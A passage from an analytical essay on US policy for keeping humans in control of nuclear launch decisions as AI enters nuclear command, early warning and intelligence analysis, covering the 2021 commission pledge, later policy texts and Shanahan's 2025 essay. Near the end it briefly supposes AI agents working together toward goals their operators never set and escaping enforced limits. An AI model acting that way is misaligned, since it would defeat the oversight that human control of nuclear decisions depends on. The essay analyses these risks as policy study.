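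The two organizations' work was also harder to separate than Shanahan's exception implied. Richard told the Defense Writers Group that nuclear and conventional command and control "have always been intertwined" and that no country has ever completely separated them. In July 2021 VanHerck, NORAD's commander, named the JAIC among the organizations whose support had been crucial to his experiments. By then the JAIC was helping to build warning tools for him, even if it never worked on a nuclear system.

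## The 2021 commission's call for a public pledge

Shanahan, Hyten and Durham-Ruiz had all rejected letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but only in interviews or in answers to questions. In March 2021 a government commission recommended that the United States formally and publicly promise that no machine would make that decision, and ask Russia and China to do the same.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the fiscal year 2019 defense authorization act to study how the country should develop AI for its security. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defense until 2017, was vice chair. The commission approved its final report unanimously and sent it to Congress and the president on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission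 on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

The commission's members had close ties to the Pentagon but did not speak for it. When the draft appeared, Dastin and Dave (2021) noted in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* that its recommendations were not binding. The report is therefore evidence of what these advisers wanted the government to promise, but only weak evidence of what the Pentagon had decided.

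### The proposed promise

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made the recommendation in its report's fourth chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. It wanted the government to declare publicly that only people, and never "an AI-enabled or autonomous system", may authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted the Pentagon to include this declaration in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and the United States to press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states for similar statements.

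A columnist for The Cipher Brief called the proposed pledge one of the commission's "most dramatic recommendations". It stands out because the rest of the chapter is fairly favorable to autonomous weapons. The commission opposed a global ban on them and argued that once a person has authorized an attack, the weapon can complete the remaining steps by itself.

The commission said the pledge would show that the United States used AI responsibly, help prevent AI from escalating a conflict, calm other countries' fears of a surprise AI-enabled strike, and encourage them to make the same pledge. Most of these reasons concern stability between rivals, which Shanahan had not mentioned when he explained his caution at Georgetown. They would still apply as software improved, unlike his worry about immature technology. But they depend on how other governments react, while his principle that using nuclear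 weapons is a human decision does not.

### Whether this was already policy

The commission said the pledge would only affirm "existing U.S. policy". As evidence, it cited one sentence from the *Nuclear Matters Handbook 2020*, a Pentagon reference book, which states that a decision to use nuclear weapons requires "the explicit authorization of the President". Neither that sentence nor the rest of its chapter mentions AI.

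The handbook is also a weak authority because it describes policy that other documents set. In the same chapter, the U.S. Department of Defense lists those documents, which include presidential directives, guidance from the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and strategy documents such as the Nuclear Posture Review, but not the handbook itself. Moving the promise into the Nuclear Posture Review would therefore have given it more weight as well as more publicity.

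The commission was probably right about what officials believed. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalls in the ChinaTalk podcast *Nukes and AI* that he suggested a statement against using AI for nuclear decisions in mid-2021. He remembers Pentagon staff finding this "weird" and asking why anyone would do such a thing. If his memory is accurate, they did not want to automate a launch but saw little need for a rule against it, so the "existing policy" was more a shared assumption than a written prohibition.

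### A launch approved in advance

The assumption may no longer have been enough, because Lowther and McGiffin had already proposed a system that tested it. In their system, the president would choose the responses beforehand and AI would carry them out.

Suppose that during a crisis a president signs an order for the warning system to launch a particular strike on Russian missile bases if it detects a large attack on American missile silos. Three weeks later, at 3 a.m., while the president is asleep, the software indicates that such an attack is under way and sends the launch order.

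The handbook's sentence does not clearly forbid a strike that the president authorized explicitly and in writing before the warning, because it does not specify that the authorization must come afterward. The surrounding text describes a quite different process, in which the president hears about the likely results and legal implications of a strike and weighs the advice of senior officials. But it describes how the decision would normally be made and does not exclude other ways.

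According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the president could delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons to others in the chain of command, an option officials considered necessary during the Cold War. If permission given to a general in advance can count as presidential authorization, the handbook's sentence alone does not rule out treating permission given to a computer the same way.

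The commission's wording is better because it mentions AI and prohibits it from making the decision. Whether it covers the 3 a.m. launch depends on which step counts as the decision. If it was the president's signature, a human made the decision and the software followed instructions. If it was the judgment that the attack the president had in mind was now happening, the software made the decision.

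The second reading is more sensible. The signed order takes effect only when someone or something decides that its condition has been met, and a false alarm at that point would start a war. The commission almost certainly meant to forbid such a system, since it described the Soviet dead hand as a way to automate launch authorization. It also suggested that the United States, Russia and China build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, to stop those systems from escalating to nuclear use without human intervention. But the tripwires were a separate idea for future talks, not part of the proposed promise.

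A lawyer defending the 3 a.m. launch could even cite the commission's view of conventional weapons, that a human who authorizes an attack remains accountable for the steps a machine completes. Robert Work developed this view in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published the month after the final report. He wrote that only humans should decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill. He counted switching on a weapon that will find its own targets as such a decision, and allowed the weapon to finish the sequence without further oversight.

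One of Work's examples was CAPTOR, an American naval mine from 1979. Once a crew had anchored and activated it in deep water, it would listen for a Soviet submarine and release a torpedo with no further human involvement. A preapproved nuclear response would work in much the same way, since a person would set it and it would wait for a trigger. Work considered the mine safe because there were no civilians in the deep water where it operated and friendly submarines would know where the mines were. Those reasons would not apply to a nuclear launch, which his paper does not discuss, but his general rule about human decisions would not by itself exclude a preapproved one.

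A tighter promise would close the gap, for instance that no nuclear weapon will be launched unless a person orders it after learning of the attack. That would forbid the 3 a.m. launch but still allow a president to delegate authority to a general or leave a letter for submarine captains, because a person would decide at the time. A country that made this promise would lose the main benefit of the dead hand, which is that it works when everyone with the authority to decide is dead.

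Both wordings also leave open what happens after a human has decided. In the same podcast, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, imagined a president giving "blanket approval" to an option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find their targets. He noted that no American nuclear weapon works this way now. McGuire thought that only the initial decision clearly required a human and that some later decisions in a nuclear war would inevitably be delegated.

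### AI in early warning

In an endnote to the recommendation, the commission wrote that AI "should assist in some aspects" of the nuclear command system, such as early warning, early detection of launches, and combining data from several sensors. It hoped combining data would confirm what a single sensor had reported and "potentially eliminate false detections".

The recommendation therefore rules out only the narrowest of the three things an official might exclude, AI that authorizes a launch. It encourages AI that helps judge whether an attack is real, which is a form of advice. The commission did not say whether AI should rank the president's options. Its position is close to Durham-Ruiz's and more permissive than Shanahan's pause, which probably also covered advice.

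Eliminating false detections is an optimistic goal, because stricter confirmation also makes a system miss more real attacks. Suppose a satellite and a radar each detect 90% of real missiles, and their misses are independent. If the software reports a missile only when both sensors detect it, it will miss 19% of real missiles, nearly double the 10% that each sensor misses alone. Engineers can loosen the rule, but then more false alarms get through. Better software can improve this trade-off but can't remove it.

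The endnote was easy to overlook, and coverage of the January draft shows how quickly the position could be overstated. Dastin and Dave accurately reported for Reuters that the panel wanted only humans to make decisions on launching nuclear warheads. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, wrote that the panel had ruled out giving AI "any involvement" in the decision. But software that tells the president whether missiles are coming is surely involved in the decision, and the final report recommends such software. McGuire complains that people still misstate the advice as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong".

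### A promise nobody can check

The commission admitted that no country could verify such promises, but thought they might still help address "a classic prisoner's dilemma". Countries confident that others were not building risky command systems would have less reason to build their own.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. The commission's reasoning instead fits what is often called an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. The table gives illustrative scores for the United States in both games, where 4 is the best outcome. Russia's scores mirror them.

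| Who automates nuclear launch | US score, prisoner's dilemma | US score, assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Only the United States | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Only Russia | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise achieves nothing by itself. If Russia holds back, the United States scores 4 by automating and 3 by not automating. If Russia automates, the United States scores 2 by automating and 1 by not automating. Automating is better by one point in both cases, so believing Russia's promise would not change the United States' best choice.

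In the assurance game, the best choice for the United States depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to Russia holding back. Its expected payoff is 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from automating, so holding back is better when *q* is above one half. A promise that raised *q* from 40% to 60% would change the best choice from automating to holding back.

But a promise that a country can break without consequences may not raise confidence much. Suppose American officials think there is a 45% chance that Russia is keeping humans in charge. They expect Russia to sign if it is, and think there is an 80% chance that it would sign even if it is not. Its signature should raise their estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.8), or about 51%. This is just enough to change the choice in the table, but it would not change the choice of officials who started at 30%. A pledge nobody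 can check could therefore help when the two sides already nearly trust each other, but probably not otherwise.

One country's automation also may not give another much reason to copy it. A Russian system that guarantees retaliation makes attacking Russia more dangerous, but copying it would not help the United States. The United States did not build its own version of Perimeter. McGuire doubts that worry about a "dead hand gap" has driven anyone's decisions. The commission's other argument, about fear of a surprise strike, seems stronger. A country that thinks an American computer might attack without warning has a reason to prepare its own forces to launch faster. A believable American promise would reduce that fear even if no other country signed.

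The commission was much less willing to accept unverifiable promises elsewhere in the chapter. It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify compliance and because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". Such a ban would take away conventional weapons that the United States wanted, while its rivals might cheat. The United States would lose little if they broke a nuclear pledge, because it would be giving up only a system it did not want.

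The commission recommended research on ways to check future agreements. One idea was for AI weapons to keep tamper-proof records of their actions, which foreign inspectors could examine if they suspected cheating. This would work poorly for nuclear launch, because the records would come only from exercises and would not reveal an automatic mode that a country kept switched off until a crisis.

### Why Russia or China might refuse

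In another endnote, the commission conceded that some leaders might automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order. It thought a political agreement was unlikely to address that concern. This is a serious problem for the argument from reassurance, because no US promise would make such leaders trust their own officers more.

Russia may be such a case. McGuire says it has an automated system because its leaders do not trust their people to use the weapons and have more reason to fear losing their chain of command in a first strike. He thinks the United States has neither problem to the same degree. If he is right, the pledge would be easiest to get from countries that would not have automated anyway.

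However, a leader who doubts that crews will obey could make the launch decision himself and have machines, rather than crews, transmit and execute the order. The proposed promise covers only decisions to authorize nuclear use, so he could sign it in good faith. The agreement might then be easier to reach than the commission feared, but it would remove less danger, since nobody below the leader could refuse a mistaken order.

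The commission reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks with Americans had been "hesitant to state" that China would make an equivalent commitment. It did not name them or give their reasons. People in unofficial talks usually cannot commit their governments, so their hesitation is weak evidence that Beijing wanted to automate any part of nuclear command. The commission also noted that Chinese experts had been active in several unofficial talks on military AI, which it took as a possible sign of interest in official talks. In 2024, China joined the United States in a statement on human control.

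If Russia and China refused, the commission wanted "a strong international pressure campaign" to condemn them. Pressure might produce signatures, but it would also make them less informative. In the example above, a Russia that had automated would sign 80% of the time. If the threat of condemnation raised that to 100%, its signature would leave American officials' confidence unchanged at 45%. The commission's aim of embarrassing rivals therefore interferes with its aim of using the pledge to reassure them.

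### What Work and Schmidt said

Work was enthusiastic about autonomy in most other weapons. In January 2021 he said that autonomous weapons were expected to make fewer mistakes than people, and that it was "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis". He and Schmidt discussed the subject again with reporters in September 2022, after the commission had ended, in a session included in the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022). Work said that if tests showed an autonomous system outperforming humans at a task, "we would be crazy not to" use it.

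He made an exception, apparently for nuclear launch. The "most dangerous" systems, he said, were those that might "unilaterally order a preemptive or a retaliatory strike". He called them extraordinarily destabilizing and suggested that all the competitors discuss avoiding them, possibly through "AI arms control", the term Shanahan had found unhelpful. He objected to their effect on stability, not their error rate, so he would presumably have opposed even a system that made fewer mistakes than the warning team in Colorado. The word "unilaterally" leaves the same gap as the proposed pledge, because a system acting on a president's advance approval is arguably not acting alone.

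Work also gave an example where speed does justify delegation. The Navy's Aegis system can choose which of 100 incoming missiles to shoot down while a sailor supervises, because no human could choose fast enough. Lowther and McGiffin made a similar argument about nuclear attack. But a few seconds can save a ship because Aegis destroys the incoming missiles, which nuclear retaliation does not do.

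Work also said that if people do only what a machine recommends, "then get rid of the human". He was arguing for training commanders to know when to rely on AI. His remark raises a problem for the kind of AI the commission supported, because a president with a few minutes to decide and little such training might simply accept the software's assessment. That would still count as a human decision under the pledge.

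Schmidt said the commission's work had taught him that human control of nuclear weapons was a core part of the American system, but that there were "not the same rules in other countries". He called this a surprise and did not say which countries he meant. He also thought that the real issue with AI in war generally was "the compression of time", because systems would have to decide faster than people can. Time pressure was also the main argument for the dead hand. The pledge would commit the United States to rejecting that argument for nuclear launch, though a president who found it convincing could withdraw the pledge.

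## From remarks to written policy, 2022–2026

The commission wanted its pledge to appear in the next Nuclear Posture Review, which the Biden administration published in October 2022. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) requires a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This promise is broader than the commission's, which covered only the decision itself, but it is less explicit because the sentence does not mention AI.

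### "Informing" as well as "executing"

Missile warning informs the president's decision, so this wording requires a person to take part in the warning process. Software could not send its own assessment of an attack straight to the president's screen. The requirement is close to what Hyten said in 2018 about needing people at critical points. It goes further than the principle Shanahan stated at Georgetown, which concerned only the human decision.

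The wording also closes most of the gap in the commission's pledge. A president might approve a launch in advance and be asleep when the software detects an attack. Who made the decision then matters less, because a person must take part both in detecting the attack, which informs the decision, and in sending the order, which executes it.

One weakness of the promise is that it does not define "critical". Choosing a route for a launch order is arguably critical, since a bad choice could lose the order, but no officer could approve each of the millions of possible routes in the network Hyten wanted. Another weakness is that the promise requires a person to take part in a step but not to understand it. An officer who confirms a track that software has already cleaned up is in the loop, even without knowing that the sensors disagreed. The review therefore permits AI that advises on a launch,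 as long as a person passes the advice along.

The sentence comes in a passage about accidental and unauthorized nuclear use, next to remarks on alert levels and reliable sensors, so the Pentagon was presenting it as a general safeguard rather than as a policy on AI. The same passage contradicts much of the argument for a dead hand. According to it, US forces could withstand a first attack, and the most plausible scenarios would allow time for "full deliberation." Those scenarios presumably exclude the case that worried Lowther and McGiffin, a surprise attack with six minutes' warning.

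Three months earlier, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used similar words in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. They called this long-standing policy, and the paper did not mention AI. "Involvement" is vaguer than "in the loop", because an officer who only watches and can intervene is also involved, though "control" suggests something stronger. The three governments may have chosen flexible terms because they were offering the promise for the whole conference to endorse.

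### A clause removed, and a statement with China

The State Department then tried to apply the wording to AI. Its 2023 draft of a declaration on the responsible military use of AI asked governments to keep human control and involvement in the same set of actions. The final version dropped this clause and does not mention nuclear weapons, as Shanahan points out in an endnote to his 2025 essay. He does not explain why. Perhaps US officials wanted as many governments as possible to endorse the declaration, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. Removing the clause did not release the United States from the promise it had already made in the Nuclear Posture Review, but it meant that the other governments that endorsed the declaration took on no nuclear commitment.

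In October 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework alongside its national security memorandum on AI, NSM-25, that barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. The rule applied only to the US government.

The next month Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima. According to the White House, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was an achievement, given the hesitation that the commission had reported among Chinese participants in unofficial talks. But the statement covers only the decision. China could keep to it and still build software that judges whether an attack is under way and recommends a response, or have machines carry out a leader's order without any crew.

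Summaries of the statement tend to broaden it. Shanahan describes it as an agreement that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described a US defense bill's clause on human action in executing the president's decisions as a policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on. The White House's sentence does not mention execution. Both leaders may have had it in mind, but neither publicly committed to it.

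### What Congress wrote

The bill Nextgov described became law in December 2024. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense authorization act, opens with Congress's view that careful use of AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modeling of nuclear weapons. It then makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". These safeguards include the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use and the validation of messages from command authorities.

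A positive action is something a person does, so the principle excludes a launch with a human only on the loop, where an officer merely fails to stop it. But the section concerns what happens after the president decides, and its operative sentence does not mention informing that decision. If software judged that an attack was under way, picked a response the president had approved months earlier and sent the order, missile crews who then turned their keys would have taken positive human actions. One could object that the crews had not validated a message from a command authority, because a computer had sent it, but the section does not settle this.

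The section is also weakly worded, using "should", and it sets no penalty and withholds no money. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a news release from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents it as ensuring that final authorization stays "firmly under human control". The law assumes that the president decides, but it does not directly ban letting AI do so. Encode also describes the provision as allowing AI in early warning, which is a fair reading, although strengthening the "security" of warning networks could mean only protecting them from hackers.

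Congress seems to have done little more on the subject the following year. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists' overview of the defense authorization act signed in December 2025, lists no provision on AI in nuclear command, though it covers only notable provisions.

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense act with a firmer ban, which would prohibit the use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A bipartisan group in Congress had sought such a ban in 2023. This wording better covers the case of the sleeping president, because the software's judgment that an attack had begun would initiate the launch. It does not cover using AI to inform the decision. The committee also left out Sen.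 Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal, made eight days earlier, to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons, so software could still reorder the target list.

The nuclear ban is an exception in a draft that otherwise urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, much as Shanahan's pause was in 2019. In *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), Senator Slotkin's office said the draft ensures "a human is on the switch" for a nuclear launch. That sounds like a rule about carrying out a launch order, while the phrase Liang quotes is about deciding whether to launch.

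By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version of the act, but the Senate version had passed only in committee. Cooper and Burke (2026) compare the two in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Liang called the House committee's text on military AI sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon, and thought the Senate's provisions faced an uncertain path.

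| Text | Names AI? | Covers informing the decision? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied working paper, July 2022 | No | Yes | Human control and involvement in informing and executing |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | No | Yes | A human in the loop for informing and executing |
| Draft US declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | As in the working paper; absent from the final version |
| White House framework, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | No use of AI to remove the human in the loop |
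| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Only in the surrounding passage | No | Human control over the decision |
| Defense act, December 2024 | Yes | No | Positive human action in executing the decision |
| Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Yes | No | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate |

The word "informing" appears in the texts a US administration could issue by itself or with two close allies. It is missing from the agreement with China and from the legislation, which would be harder for a later president to abandon. One reason may be that the military gives up almost nothing under a ban on AI in launch decisions, while a rule about informing would affect software it wants.

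### The position in late 2026

The Trump administration has made it less certain that the promise about informing still applies. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that rescinded and replaced NSM-25. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The 2024 framework depended on NSM-25, so its nuclear rule probably lapsed too, unless the administration has kept it in some other form.

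The Pentagon was also loosening other limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which companies must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The department later took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang reports that NSPM-11 also requires the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. None of this was about nuclear launch, but if the law is the only limit on how the military uses a model, the law's wording matters more, and the law in force on nuclear weapons uses only the word "should," adopted in 2024.

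Liang does not report that the administration has withdrawn the 2022 promise of a human in the loop. When the Senate committee questioned Vice Adm. Richard Correll in late 2025 about his nomination to lead STRATCOM, it treated a new Nuclear Posture Review as still to come. The commitment to a human launch decision therefore probably survives in late 2026, partly as law and partly as habit. The promise to keep a human in the loop when informing that decision rests mainly on the previous administration's review, and the current administration can replace that review at any time.

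STRATCOM had meanwhile made AI assistance its stated policy. Gen. Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor as commander, said in October 2024 that AI gave leaders "decision advantage" but that there must be "a human decision in the loop" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*, 2025). In March 2025 he told senators that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority.

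Correll took over in December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, he answered "Yes" when asked whether the president should be the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. The committee asked him eleven questions about NC3, and neither the questions nor his answers mention AI. He did promise to "explore all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for keeping the network reliable. He also wanted to feed real-time data from non-traditional sensors into the missile-warning system. People already cannot read all the existing data, so adding more would probably increase the demand for machine learning.

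He has been more direct since taking command. In remarks reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said the country that first harnesses AI responsibly for sensing, planning, command and control and other tasks will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". He wanted to integrate AI in a way that "preserves human judgment and reduces the risks of miscalculation". When he opened STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium, he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the military's current modernization efforts, according to a paraphrase in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

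Correll was speaking about AI in the military generally, so he may not have meant nuclear "command and control" specifically. Preserving human judgment is a looser commitment than keeping a human in the loop. An officer who glances at a recommendation and approves it has exercised judgment of a sort, and the phrase does not specify which steps need a person. Correll's quoted remarks do not restate the stricter rule, but one speech is not enough to conclude that he has given it up.

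### Shanahan's 2025 essay

Shanahan returned to the subject in September 2025, five years after retiring. He now called automating launch authority one of the gravest risks, but "well understood and relatively easy to proscribe". He was more worried about AI that shapes what leaders believe before they decide, a use that neither the agreement with China nor the 2024 act covers.

Agreeing to condemn launch automation is the only easy part of banning it. Finding wording that covers an order approved in advance took several attempts, and nobody has a good way to check whether a country complies. Shanahan thinks formal international agreements are unlikely soon. But he is probably right that the other risks are harder to ban, because they come from software with legitimate uses, and often from more than one program.

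The first danger he describes is that a small error in one model can have large effects once other models build on its output. For example, suppose officers put the chance of an incoming attack at 1 in 10,000, and an intelligence model mistakenly reports unusual activity at a missile base. Properly weighed, the report might raise that chance tenfold, to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose three other models each pass the report on as their own finding. A program that treats these as three independent reports would multiply the odds by ten three times, giving a probability of about 9%. This could happen without any tampering, even if every model except the first worked as designed.

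Linked systems can also behave in ways that nobody programmed, which Shanahan calls emergent behavior. For example, one program might flag a base as suspicious, and another might then send satellites to look at it more often. The extra looks would produce more sightings of vehicles, which the first program would register as a rise in activity. Testing each program separately would not reveal this feedback loop.

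People may fail to catch such errors because of automation bias, which Shanahan expects to be worse in a crisis, when leaders are short of time and under extreme stress. He also expects enemies to exploit this bias, for instance with forged videos of leaders or disinformation meant to distort the warning signs analysts watch for. In an endnote he adds that he is "equally wary" of people who dismiss a machine in favor of gut instinct. This caveat is useful because an officer who ignores a correct warning could also cause a disaster.

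A second danger is AI in systems outside NC3. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan calls the number of conventional and intelligence systems that feed into them, or could, "staggering". Even if STRATCOM examined every model inside NC3, a model in a drone program could still affect what the president hears, and the president might not know that AI was involved. One of Shanahan's examples is Project Maven, which he once ran and whose testing he defended to senators in 2019. He wants the government to map these influences, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and show the results to senior leaders.

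Shanahan considers large language models, the programs behind chatbots, a more immediate risk than people assume. An analyst might ask one to condense 200 reports on a Russian exercise and paste the answer into a briefing, where a general would see it under the analyst's name. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so "brittle" may already be out of date. His other concerns remain more relevant, since there is little real data on nuclear crises to learn from and nobody may know that a model was used. He proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This would take little effort, and commanders would at least know which paragraphs to question.

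Finally, he expects the military to adopt AI agents, which pursue goals across several systems with little supervision. He thinks enforcing limits on agents will be far harder than assigning them tasks. This is consistent with his view that launch automation is easy to prohibit if the ban works through equipment rather than instructions, because an agent with no connection to the launch system cannot launch anything, whatever its goals. It is much harder to disconnect an agent from the information that leaders use, because gathering and sorting information is its purpose.

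### What changed after Georgetown

The principle that a human must decide on nuclear use has not changed since 2019. Shanahan still wants the military to adopt AI widely and expects it to be very valuable in areas such as warhead design and weapon safety.

His concern has widened from nuclear command to everything connected to it. At Georgetown, he was enthusiastic about AI everywhere except in nuclear command. By 2025 he saw that keeping AI out of nuclear command offers limited protection if AI in all the other areas supplies its information. He also thought that some uses might prove so dangerous in combination that they would need "outright prohibitions", which go further than a pause.

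He had also become less confident in testing. In 2019 he expected experiments, simulations and wargames to show what AI could do. In the essay he calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", because no model can capture the whole nuclear enterprise in a real crisis. He says less about AI's immaturity, which might pass with time, and more about problems of control, opacity and accountability that he considers inherent in all AI. These problems give him a lasting reason for caution about AI outside the launch decision, a reason he did not offer in his Georgetown remarks.

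He has largely dropped two of his earlier attitudes. He had found the term "arms control" unhelpful for AI, but now suggests arms control talks as one possible place to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. He had also told senators that Maven's algorithms were light years from Skynet, but now warns that agents might work together toward goals their operators never set. He also no longer speaks of simply pausing. He writes that the goal is "not to halt AI adoption" but to understand its unintended consequences, and asks for studies, disclosure and attempts to break the systems before an enemy does.

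### Whether anyone intends to put AI in NC3

The essay's most doubtful claim is that no nuclear state is known to plan to bring AI "directly" into NC3 or into its "formal" decision procedures. STRATCOM's statements are evidence of such an intention, even if Shanahan meant only newer systems that learn. Durham-Ruiz, as director of STRATCOM's NC3 center, wanted machine learning to help move information between sensors, leaders and weapons. Cotton promised to use AI to speed up decisions, and his command's decisions include advice to the president on nuclear options.

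Shanahan quotes Cotton's promise as a model of the public statements that leaders should make about human control. He also writes that AI is likely to enter NC3 systems over the next decade and play a larger part in supporting nuclear decisions. He could reply that these are forecasts, and that STRATCOM had not announced AI in any particular NC3 system or in the formal procedure for a launch. The claim may be true if "directly" and "formal" are read that narrowly, but a reader who took it to mean that the US military had no plans for AI in NC3 would be badly misled.

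He also warns that just appearing to put AI into nuclear command could be destabilizing. If he is right, STRATCOM's public enthusiasm is risky even if its software works perfectly, because Russian or Chinese planners may assume the worst about that software.

The people who favor more AI in NC3 have a good case, and Shanahan accepts much of it. Better early warning and more consistent tracking of enemy forces could make a mistaken launch less likely. AI could also help verify arms control agreements. Shanahan himself says that people are and will remain "highly fallible", so human judgment is not a perfect alternative.

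Speeding up the warning process can also give the president more time to decide. The warning team has three minutes to reach its verdict. If software cut that to one minute, a president who would otherwise have had eight minutes would have ten. This helps only if the president uses the extra minutes to think, and Cotton's phrase "accelerate decision-making" could equally mean reaching the decision sooner.

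Shanahan's argument about neighboring systems is another reason to allow some AI inside NC3. If AI is going to influence nuclear decisions anyway, it may be safer to have some of it there, where STRATCOM sets the requirements and certifies the equipment, than to let it in through an intelligence summary that nobody has checked. A tested model that labels its output as machine-made would be better than an analyst's undisclosed chatbot. But adding the tested model wouldn't stop analysts from using chatbots without disclosing it, so the military would still need the disclosure rule.

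These arguments are strongest for warning that comes hours or days ahead, when people can check what the software reports, and for moving messages through damaged networks. They are much weaker for software that ranks the president's options in the last few minutes, when a quick answer is attractive but no one has time to find out how the software reached it.
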